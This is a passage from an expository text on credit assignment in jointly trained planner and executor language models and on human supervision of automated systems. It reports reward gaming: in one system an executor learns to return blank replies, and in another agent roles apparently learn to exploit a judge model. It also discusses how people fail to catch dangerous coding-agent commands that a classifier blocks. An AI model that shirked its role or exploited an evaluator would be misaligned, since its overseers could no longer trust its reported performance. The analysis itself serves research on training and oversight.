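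*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longer version of ReMA often produces a "lazy agent", a role that contributes almost nothing. In one run, the agents were asked how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The planner noticed the repeated L but not the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The executor gave a blank reply. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the executor wrote 2,520 as the answer.

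The executor was instructed to reason step by step and follow the planner, and the planner was instructed to reflect on intermediate results. Under those instructions, the planner was responsible for both the error and the missed check. But the executor might have caught the mistake if it had done its own count. Zhang and colleagues later built a repaired system, and in one run of it the planner left the counting to the executor, which found both repeated letters and got 1,260.

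Zhang and colleagues measured each role's contribution with *attention suppression*. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. They blocked all attention to one step of the conversation, left the other steps available, and compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block. They measured the difference using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. A step with a low score had little effect on the next step.

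Before training, both roles had a substantial influence. During ReMA training, the executor's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The table gives scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Problems solved | Executor's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | Substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% | Much lower than the planner's |
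| Trained with ReMA, with an added prompt | 75.6% | Higher, but still below the untrained level |
| Zhang and colleagues' repair | 78.4% | Grows during training |

The added prompt told the planner to leave the final calculation to the executor and told the executor never to give an empty reply.

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent is only three problems, too few to show that training did any harm. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, ReMA raised the average from 50.2 to 52.0 per cent. But training a single model to solve the problems alone raised it to 55.1 per cent, so the second role brought no benefit to justify adding it.

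Attention suppression measures influence rather than usefulness, so a persuasive mistake would score highly. It also has trouble with repetition, because if the executor copies the planner's calculation, hiding either version may change little while the other is still visible. The but-for test fails in the same way when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome.

### Dividing by the number of turns

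Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of ReMA's training objective. The objective is an average over all the attempts at a question. If we leave out two terms that limit the size of each update, attempt $i$ contributes

$$J_i = \frac{\hat A_i}{T_i}\left(r_{i,1} + r_{i,2} + \dots + r_{i,T_i}\right).$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of turns in attempt $i$, and $r_{i,t}$ compares how likely the current model is to write turn $t$ with how likely the model that wrote it was. The division by $T_i$ is there to stop long attempts from dominating training. It also means that turn $t$ contributes

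$$g_{i,t} = \frac{\hat A_i}{T_i}\,\nabla_\theta r_{i,t}$$

to the update, before averaging over the attempts.

Suppose the executor can reply to the first instruction with a blank, which leads to a two-turn run, or with a calculation, which leads to a four-turn run. Suppose also that both runs succeed and the terms $\nabla_\theta r_{i,t}$ are equally large. The blank reply then gets a weight of 1/2 and the calculation 1/4, so training reinforces the blank reply twice as strongly. In general, the shorter run has the stronger effect unless the longer run's term is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths.

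Zhang and colleagues write that this preference for short runs also holds when both runs fail, because the shorter one "is penalized less". Their formula implies the opposite:

| Run | Advantage | Turns | Weight on each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | +1 | 2 | +1/2 |
| Long success | +1 | 4 | +1/4 |
| Short failure | −1 | 2 | −1/2 |
| Long failure | −1 | 4 | −1/4 |

Their theorem compares only the sizes of the updates. After a failure, a larger update pushes the model more strongly away from what it did, so the formula penalises the short failure twice as much.

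This weakens the explanation considerably. If the four runs in the table come from one group of attempts, the weights for the short runs add up to zero, and so do the weights for the long ones. GRPO measures success against the group's average, so dividing by the number of turns creates no overall preference between two replies if they succeed equally often and each reply's successes are as long as its failures. It would create a preference if, for example, blank replies led to two-turn successes and four-turn failures, because $+1/2$ and $-1/4$ add up to $+1/4$.

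Zhang and colleagues found that runs with blank or copied replies were shorter on average during the first 20 training steps, but they did not report successes and failures separately. Removing the division reduced but did not eliminate the laziness. When they restored the division but kept the rest of their fix, the score on OlympiadBench fell from 52.3 to 47.9 per cent. The division therefore seems to do harm, but the theorem does not establish how.

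The shared reward is a simpler explanation for at least part of the problem. Once the planner has solved a task by itself, the executor loses no reward by returning a blank reply. The reward also gives the planner no incentive to leave the work to the executor.

The full repair, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division and gives each step its own advantage:

$$A_t = \tilde A + 0.1\,\tilde C_t + 0.1\,\tilde R_t.$$

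$\tilde A$ reflects the final answer. $\tilde C_t$ is meant to reward steps that influence the next one. It is averaged over similar steps in other attempts so that it depends less on wording. $\tilde R_t$ applies when the executor discards its earlier replies and starts again. It is positive if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

The printed formula behind $\tilde C_t$ subtracts in the wrong order, so it would reward steps for having less influence. This is probably a misprint, since both roles' influence grew during training. That growth is weak evidence of better teamwork because training rewarded influence directly. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence. The repaired pair averaged 58.4 per cent on the seven benchmarks, compared with 55.1 per cent for the single model.

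### Changing one role at a time

As with the levels of a hierarchy, freezing one role while training the other makes the joint score easier to interpret and keeps stored data from going out of date. But the role being trained can still adapt to the frozen role's weaknesses. A planner paired with an executor that often makes arithmetic errors may learn to do the arithmetic itself, which would improve the score and leave the executor with less to do.

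Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, froze each role in turn. Their agent answers questions by searching for text and images. The planner writes a search plan, the executor carries it out, and the planner may then revise the plan once. In the first stage, the planner stays fixed while the executor learns from the reward

$$0.7\,(\text{correct answer}) + 0.2\,(\text{valid tool use}) + 0.1\,(\text{correct format}).$$

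In the second stage, the executor stays fixed and the planner learns.

The planner's reward rose more slowly than the executor's. Qiao and colleagues explain that the planner affects the answer only through what the executor does, so the planner's feedback is less direct and less stable. Freezing the executor therefore stops it from changing while the planner learns, but does not remove the noise in its behaviour.

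Training the planner still helped. With the same trained executor, a trained planner with 8 billion parameters beat an untrained one with 32 billion by an average of 2.4 percentage points on seven tests with images and 1.7 on four with text only. Qiao and colleagues did not compare alternating between the two roles with training both at once, so the result does not show that alternation caused the gain.

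Each role also adapts to a particular version of the other. The executor learned to follow the original planner, which then changed in the second stage. A planner's value depends on its executor even when the executor is frozen. Qiao and colleagues later trained planners with commercial models as executors, whose parameters they could not change. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the whole system improved on the executor alone by 6.4 points with GPT-5.4 but only 1.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

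### Several executions of one plan

Another approach keeps a plan fixed instead of a role. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) train a planner that divides a task into subtasks, then decides how workers should tackle each one, for example by giving it to one worker or having several debate it. A separate program chooses the workers, which are language models that do not change during training.

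For each task, the planner samples several decompositions, and for each decomposition it samples $k$ ways for the workers to collaborate. Let $Q_{j,l}$ be the quality of the result when decomposition $j$ is combined with collaboration plan $l$, and let $\bar Q_j$ be the average for decomposition $j$. If we ignore the cost of using more workers, the credit for each decision is

$$A^{\text{collaboration}}_{j,l} = Q_{j,l} - \bar Q_j, \qquad A^{\text{decomposition}}_j = \bar Q_j - \text{mean}(\bar Q).$$

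Suppose that only one of four combinations succeeds:

| | First collaboration plan | Second collaboration plan | Average | Credit for decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Decomposition B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Here decomposition A receives positive credit in both runs, whereas a single shared reward would give it negative credit in the failed run. The difference between the runs affects only the credit for the collaboration plans, which get $+0.5$ and $-0.5$.

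On eight benchmarks, separating credit this way raised the average score from 49.6 to 51.9 per cent. A version that also penalised using extra workers scored 51.5 per cent and made about 31 per cent fewer calls to them. When Wu and Lu kept the learned decompositions but gave every subtask to the same worker, the score was still 50.4 per cent, so most of the planner's benefit came from how it divided the task.

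The method judges a decomposition by the average result of the executions that the current system produces. A decomposition that would work well with a better collaboration plan can therefore get a low score, much as a good subgoal can in HIRO when the low level cannot yet reach it. The method also separates responsibility only between the planner's own two decisions, so if every execution of a plan fails because the workers are weak, comparing those executions cannot show that the workers are at fault.

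Wu and Lu's system was easier to transfer to new workers because its planner does not choose among them. With an entirely new set of workers, it scored 50.2 per cent without retraining. Conductor, an earlier system whose planner learns to choose particular workers, beat the best single worker by 4.8 points with the original set but by only 0.1 with the new one.

### Removing one agent's contribution

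Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, ask what would have happened without one of the agents. Their method, CCPO, gives agent $i$ the credit

$$\Delta_i = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\neg i},$$

where $R_{\neg i}$ is the reward after removing that agent. They test it with a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads the reasoning and answers. To remove the Thinker, they have the Solver answer the question alone. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker's credit is:

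| Thinker and Solver together | Solver alone | Shared reward | Thinker's credit under CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues also prove that subtracting $R_{\neg i}$ leaves the agent's average update unchanged, because the Solver's solo result does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. Over many runs, the raw credit therefore has the same average effect on the Thinker's training as the shared reward, even though it seems to remove the incentive to be lazy by giving no credit to a Thinker that makes no difference. Its advantage has to come from less noisy updates, which the proof guarantees only under certain conditions, or from later adjustments to the scores.

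The comparison also can't be made for the Solver, because removing the Solver leaves no answer to score. Li and colleagues instead train the Solver on a mixture of the team's result and the result it gets alone. In ReMA the executor became lazy, but CCPO's main test applies to the planner.

With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Other results were mixed. On the smaller AMC23 test, the score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57.5 to 45.0 per cent. With a different training algorithm, OLMo3-7B fell from 87.0 to 84.4 per cent on MATH500. These are single runs, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

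Li and colleagues also ran a simpler test that may be more useful for attribution. They removed the Thinker after training and had the Solver work alone. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0 to 56.4 per cent for the smallest model, from 77.6 to 76.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53.4 to 52.0 for Llama 3.1-8B. The Solvers were therefore using the Thinker's reasoning, though two of the three gained little from it.

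### Training a role to judge the other

A role can also learn to check the other's work. In Qiao and colleagues' second stage, the planner decides whether to accept the executor's first answer or revise the plan. Its reward is

$$0.7\,(\text{final answer correct}) + 0.2\,(\text{first answer correct}) + 0.05\,(\text{right decision to accept or revise}) + 0.05\,(\text{correct format}).$$

A planner that accepts a wrong answer gets a reward of 0.05, for the format alone. If it recognises the error but the revision fails, it gets 0.10, and if the revision succeeds, it gets 0.80. Detecting an error therefore adds only 0.05 unless the executor then corrects it. The planner also learns to check one frozen executor, so it may judge that executor's typical mistakes better than another's.

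Li and colleagues' second method, SEPO, has the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other. The ratings determine each agent's share of the credit. An agent whose share is larger than usual gets a slightly higher reward when the answer is right and a slightly lower one when it is wrong, so exaggerating its contribution helps an agent only if the answer is right. The adjustment is never more than 0.2, while the answer itself earns $+1$ or $-1$, so the ratings cannot make the reward for a wrong answer positive.

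SEPO matched or slightly beat the shared reward on MATH500 in all three tests, including one with two different models as Thinker and Solver. These results measure only task accuracy, so they do not show whether the ratings identified the agent at fault or stayed honest as the agents learned.

Zhang and colleagues instead tried scoring every turn in ReMA with a separate, fixed judge model. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, and they suspect the roles had learned to exploit the judge. However, the formula they give adds the judge's score to the ratio $r_{i,t}$ instead of to the reward. GRPO stops reinforcing a successful turn once this ratio is well above 1, so a high score from the judge could have prevented learning from good turns. The collapse is therefore poor evidence against judges in general.

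### Evidence in favour of joint training

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, found that planning and execution worked better when one model learned both. Their tasks include household chores in a text-based simulation, word puzzles and mazes. Training has three stages:

1. The executor learns to follow plans written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. It earns 2 points for an action that fully complies with the plan, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none, along with rewards for format and for completing the task.
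2. The planner learns to write plans, with a reward for their quality.
3. Both roles train together, and the reward depends only on format and the joint result.

When Lu and colleagues trained the planner and executor as two separate models, the average score across three base models fell from 69.6 to 65.7, a relative drop of 5.63 per cent. But the separate models also did not go through the third stage, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of joint training from that of sharing one network.

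When Lu and colleagues applied all the rewards at once from the start, the average was 67.3, which does not favour that approach. They suggest that an executor that cannot yet follow a plan gives the planner conflicting signals.

Early in the third stage, the planner's score dipped and then recovered, while the joint score kept rising. Lu and colleagues suspect that the planner was adjusting its plans to what the executor could do. The dip may also have occurred because the third stage stopped rewarding plan quality directly. The planner's score depends partly on whether the executor's actions match the plan, so it doesn't measure the planner alone. An engineer who saw only the dip might wrongly conclude that the planner had become worse.

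ReMA and PilotRL differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. A planner for mathematics can write the whole solution itself and leave the executor to copy it. PilotRL's planner cannot move through a maze, so the executor has to act. PilotRL also rewards the executor for following plans before it trains both roles on the joint result. In ReMA's simpler version, the executor must write the only solution, so it can't submit a blank reply either. Wan and colleagues report that this version outperformed single-model training on average.

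### Following, ignoring and repairing the plan

A planner and executor that share a reward for the right answer receive it whether or not the executor followed the plan. Oota and colleagues measured how often language models follow their own plans. They did no joint training, but their results show how existing models behave when nothing forces them to follow a plan. Each model wrote a plan and then received it as part of its instructions, but could take any action at each step. A rule-based checker counted the plan as followed if the model carried out, in order, all the steps the checker could score, with extra actions allowed in between.

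| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1 per cent. Longer plans were kept much less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 kept 36.7 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 21.4 per cent of those with six or seven, and none of those with more than seven.

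Some runs succeeded even though they departed from the plan. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48.0 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks but kept its plan in only 27.4 per cent of runs, so at least 20.6 per cent of its runs succeeded without keeping the plan. In some of these, the executor may have silently repaired a bad plan, and in others it may have ignored a good one and found another route. Gemma kept its plan in 21.5 per cent of runs but completed only 15.3 per cent of tasks, so at least 6.2 per cent of its runs followed the plan and still failed.

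These bounds are only as reliable as the checker. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, which suggests that people also find it hard to decide whether a run followed its plan.

The executor can make a large difference even when the plans look equally good. A language-model judge gave DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans an average of 2.84 out of 3 with both the free executor and one that followed the plan step by step, updating it after each result. The step-by-step executor completed 64 per cent of tasks, while the free executor completed 48 per cent. However, the judge's ratings had almost no correlation with success on individual tasks, so plans with equal ratings may not be equally useful.

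Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce the structure of the plan. The best of these raised DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld to 92 per cent, but it tried several plans and chose among the results, so part of the gain came from more attempts. Because enforcement makes adherence automatic, a high adherence rate is also no evidence of how the executor would behave if it could depart from the plan.

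The training reward affects which of these habits an executor develops. If only the joint result counts, the executor is rewarded for repairing a bad plan, and the planner gets full credit for the repaired result. PilotRL's first stage penalizes the executor for departing from the plan, which encourages it to follow even a poor one. More of the planner's mistakes then reach the final result, where they are easier to trace, but the agent may fail more often. CCPO's comparison gives the planner no credit when a repaired plan succeeds if the executor would have succeeded alone.

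## When the corrector is a person

People who correct a machine also change, even though nobody trains them with a reward function. They stop practising the task the machine has taken over, and they learn from experience how rarely it needs correcting. When they miss a failure, colleagues and courts have to decide how much to blame them.

### Why automation removes the practice that intervention needs

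The classic argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. It concerns the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and has five main steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions. After a long spell of monitoring, the same person may overshoot and set the process swinging around its target.
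3. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People acquire this by controlling the plant and seeing what happens, and they recall it less easily if they seldom use it.
4. The operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build one up. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without it.
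5. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a task that only someone in continuous control could do well.

Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

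Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, much as an executor can hide a planner's mistakes by repairing them.

A plant may run for years before these problems appear, because its first supervisors are former manual operators who still have their skills. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should cover general strategies as well as specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at intervening.

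Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies and did not test it experimentally. Its steps do not apply equally to every supervisor. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands may keep the necessary skills by writing code every day, but have little idea what the agent has done in the last ten minutes.

### Complacency, automation bias and skill loss

Supervision can get worse in several ways. *Complacency* means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants. *Automation bias* means giving its output too much weight in a decision. *Skill loss*, or deskilling, means becoming worse at the task itself after relying on the system.

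Suppose that software marks suspicious spots on X-rays. A complacent radiologist only glances at the unmarked areas. A radiologist with automation bias sees a spot they would normally report, but lets it go because the software did not mark it. A radiologist who has lost skill misses the spot even when the software is off.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, adds a social explanation. People who share a task tend to feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave part of it to their co-workers, and the same can happen when they share it with a machine.

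Skill loss and less careful checking need different remedies. Practice without the machine could restore a lost skill, but it would not make anyone check the machine more carefully. The two problems are also hard to tell apart. To detect skill loss, one has to test people with the machine off, and even then a poor result could come from reduced effort.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when such a system was off.

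Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

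Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. As a substitute for the adenoma rate, they counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

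| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but they kept no clear benefit afterward once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

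The Polish decline has several possible explanations besides the AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and suspects that unmeasured differences between the two groups of patients remained. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and some decline there was likely by chance alone.

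Even if the AI caused the decline, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. Nearly half of the examinations in the second period were done without AI, so these doctors still regularly worked unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. That would be closer to complacency becoming a habit than to the loss of skill in Bainbridge's argument. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected help from AI, which also suggests a change in effort.

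The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence because it was prospective and compared the same doctors over a longer period. It still does not rule out a modest loss, since the interval for the experienced doctors runs from 24 per cent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 per cent higher. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

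The Polish figures also show how a change in the corrector can distort an evaluation of the whole team. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without, an apparent benefit of 2.9 points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the rate at the same centres before AI was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the unaided doctors in them had already adapted to it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether those doctors had used AI.

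### How programmers supervise coding agents

A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's behalf. The version of Claude Code covered by Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could change the settings to let it act without approval and interrupt it when they wanted to.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work from the user's request until the agent stops.

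Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users putting their attention where it is more useful. A user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble. Anthropic also acknowledges other explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Those who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

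Interruptions are weak evidence of good supervision, and a rising interruption rate does not mean that users are catching more harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of cases). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came when users had received enough help to continue alone.

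The evidence that approvals accomplish little is stronger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also had an outside firm test 1,053 paid participants, each of whom received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

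An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). People refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 (89.6 per cent). The human check would have added very little because the classifier also blocked most of the commands that people refused.

People might do better if they saw only a few requests and a classifier handled the routine ones. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the *plans* the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though some of those rejections must reflect the users' preferences rather than mistakes in the plans. The test also used an artificial environment, where a dangerous command could not damage the participants' own work. Anthropic, which developed the classifier, published the results to explain why it was making automatic checks the default.

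When mistakes are easy to reverse, users can therefore make better use of their attention by approving fewer actions and interrupting more often. Approving dozens of routine commands catches few dangerous ones, and users could spend that time reading the plan or testing the result. But an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so it can stop a long series of edits partway through but can't undo the deletion of a database. Users who give up approvals need another check that happens before actions like that.

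Neither study settles whether experienced users are better supervisors. To find out, researchers would have to measure the share of harmful actions that users stop in time and compare it across levels of experience.

### Measuring a person's share in an outcome

If a person nearly always does what the machine recommends, it is unclear how much of the outcome is due to that person. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on how well one could predict the executed action from the machine's output alone. If $Y$ is that output and $Z$ is the executed action, the person's share is

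$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}, \qquad H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

$H(Z)$ is the *entropy* of the action, a measure of how uncertain it is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the machine's output. The person's share is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of that output.

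Suppose software recommends granting half of all loan applications and refusing the other half. A loan officer makes the final decision and overrides both kinds of recommendation equally often. The officer still grants half of the loans, so $H(Z) = 1$, and the share depends only on the intervention rate $q$:

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

| Recommendations overridden | Officer's share |
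|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the last row, an officer who reverses every recommendation oddly gets a share of zero, because the machine's output again predicts the decision perfectly. The formula also gives the same credit for overriding recommendations at random as for overriding only the bad ones. Douer and Meyer avoid these cases in theory by assuming that the person is rational and knows how good the machine is, but an engineer who applied the formula to a log of real decisions could encounter both.

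The measure is an average over many future decisions, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applies to one event that has already happened. Douer and Meyer prefer an average because they want to help designers compare systems before anything goes wrong. Their model assumes that the behaviour of the person and the machine is stable. If the loan officer's override rate fell from 10 to 1 per cent over a year, the share would drop from 0.47 to 0.08, and a single figure for the whole year would not show the change.

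*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions of responsibility correlated strongly with both the participants' actual share and the share they felt they had. The main exception shows that supervisors can make the opposite mistake to complacency. People who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so took on a larger share than they should have.

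### When relying on the machine is right

A larger share of responsibility is not always better, as a case from an Israeli cheese factory shows. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines the factory's alert for empty milk containers. When the alert appears, an operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor in one of the 30 containers fails and wrongly registers a full container as empty, and flushing it ruins the milk.

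The operator can climb up and look inside first, but if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels on average. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time, while operators estimate that their own memory of which containers are full is right 90 per cent of the time. Even when the operator thinks the container still holds milk, there is a 99.775 per cent chance that it is empty. The expected costs are then

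$$\text{check first: } 0.99775 \times 750 \approx 748, \qquad \text{flush at once: } 0.00225 \times 5{,}040 \approx 11.$$

The best policy is to obey the alert every time. An operator who does so has a zero share of responsibility under the formula, because the machine's output determines every action.

The researchers then described three incidents to five employees. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. One employee, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the incident had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four (the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker) held the operator in the incident fully or almost fully responsible.

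In another incident, the operator doubted the alert, checked the container and found it was indeed empty. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the cost of the delay. An operator in that factory could therefore face blame both for trusting the alert and for checking it.

Five people are too few to show a general tendency, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The operator's colleagues also had a point about the first incident. The shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours, so a call to the manager might have saved the milk. The operator's zero share applies to the general policy, not to a case where the operator could have called for better information. But the factory could also have shown the time of the last filling on the operator's screen, so that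 nobody had to remember it or call.

Other studies also find that observers put much of the blame on the supervising person. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people held the supervisor more responsible when the AI system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. Making someone a supervisor may therefore expose them to blame even when they can do little.

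One explanation is that observers judge whether people did their duty, not how much they influenced the result. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies in which 628 participants blamed both people and machines for breaking norms. The cheese factory's managers may likewise have thought that an operator's job is to prevent this kind of loss, whatever the odds.

### Support tools and felt responsibility

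How responsible supervisors feel can depend on how the machine presents their choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten flights, the drone got into difficulty and the participant had seven seconds to choose among six actions. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six available choices and others with four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions.

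Participants with a single choice felt less responsible for crashes than everyone else did. They also felt less knowledgeable about the situation and less as though they had caused the crashes. Felt responsibility did not clearly differ between participants with two, four or six choices. Restricting choices improved decisions only when it left one choice, so supervisors felt least responsible in the version that made the drone safer.

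Participants with a single choice did not compensate by holding the developer more responsible. If real supervisors react the same way, a company could end up with a system whose supervisor feels little responsibility for it and whose developer is held no more responsible as a result.

People can also feel responsible without having control. The last flight always crashed, whatever the participant chose, and the questions about responsibility came straight afterwards. Participants with several choices felt more responsible, although none of those choices could have prevented the crash. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which give supervisors a sense of responsibility without real influence. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions, which suggests that they did not see refusal as a real alternative.

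### The moral crumple zone

Porter and colleagues take the term *moral crumple zone*, for a person who absorbs the blame for a wider failure, from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Douer and Meyer point out that designers often keep people in a system to handle unexpected events, even when those people may be unable to do so.

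The cheese factory operator fits this description well, since colleagues held the operator fully responsible for following the best available policy. The Arizona safety driver is a less clear case, because she had been negligent but she alone carried the criminal liability. A supervisor can therefore deserve some blame and still take blame that belongs to others.

### How one jury divided the fault

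In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a US jury divided the fault for a crash between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

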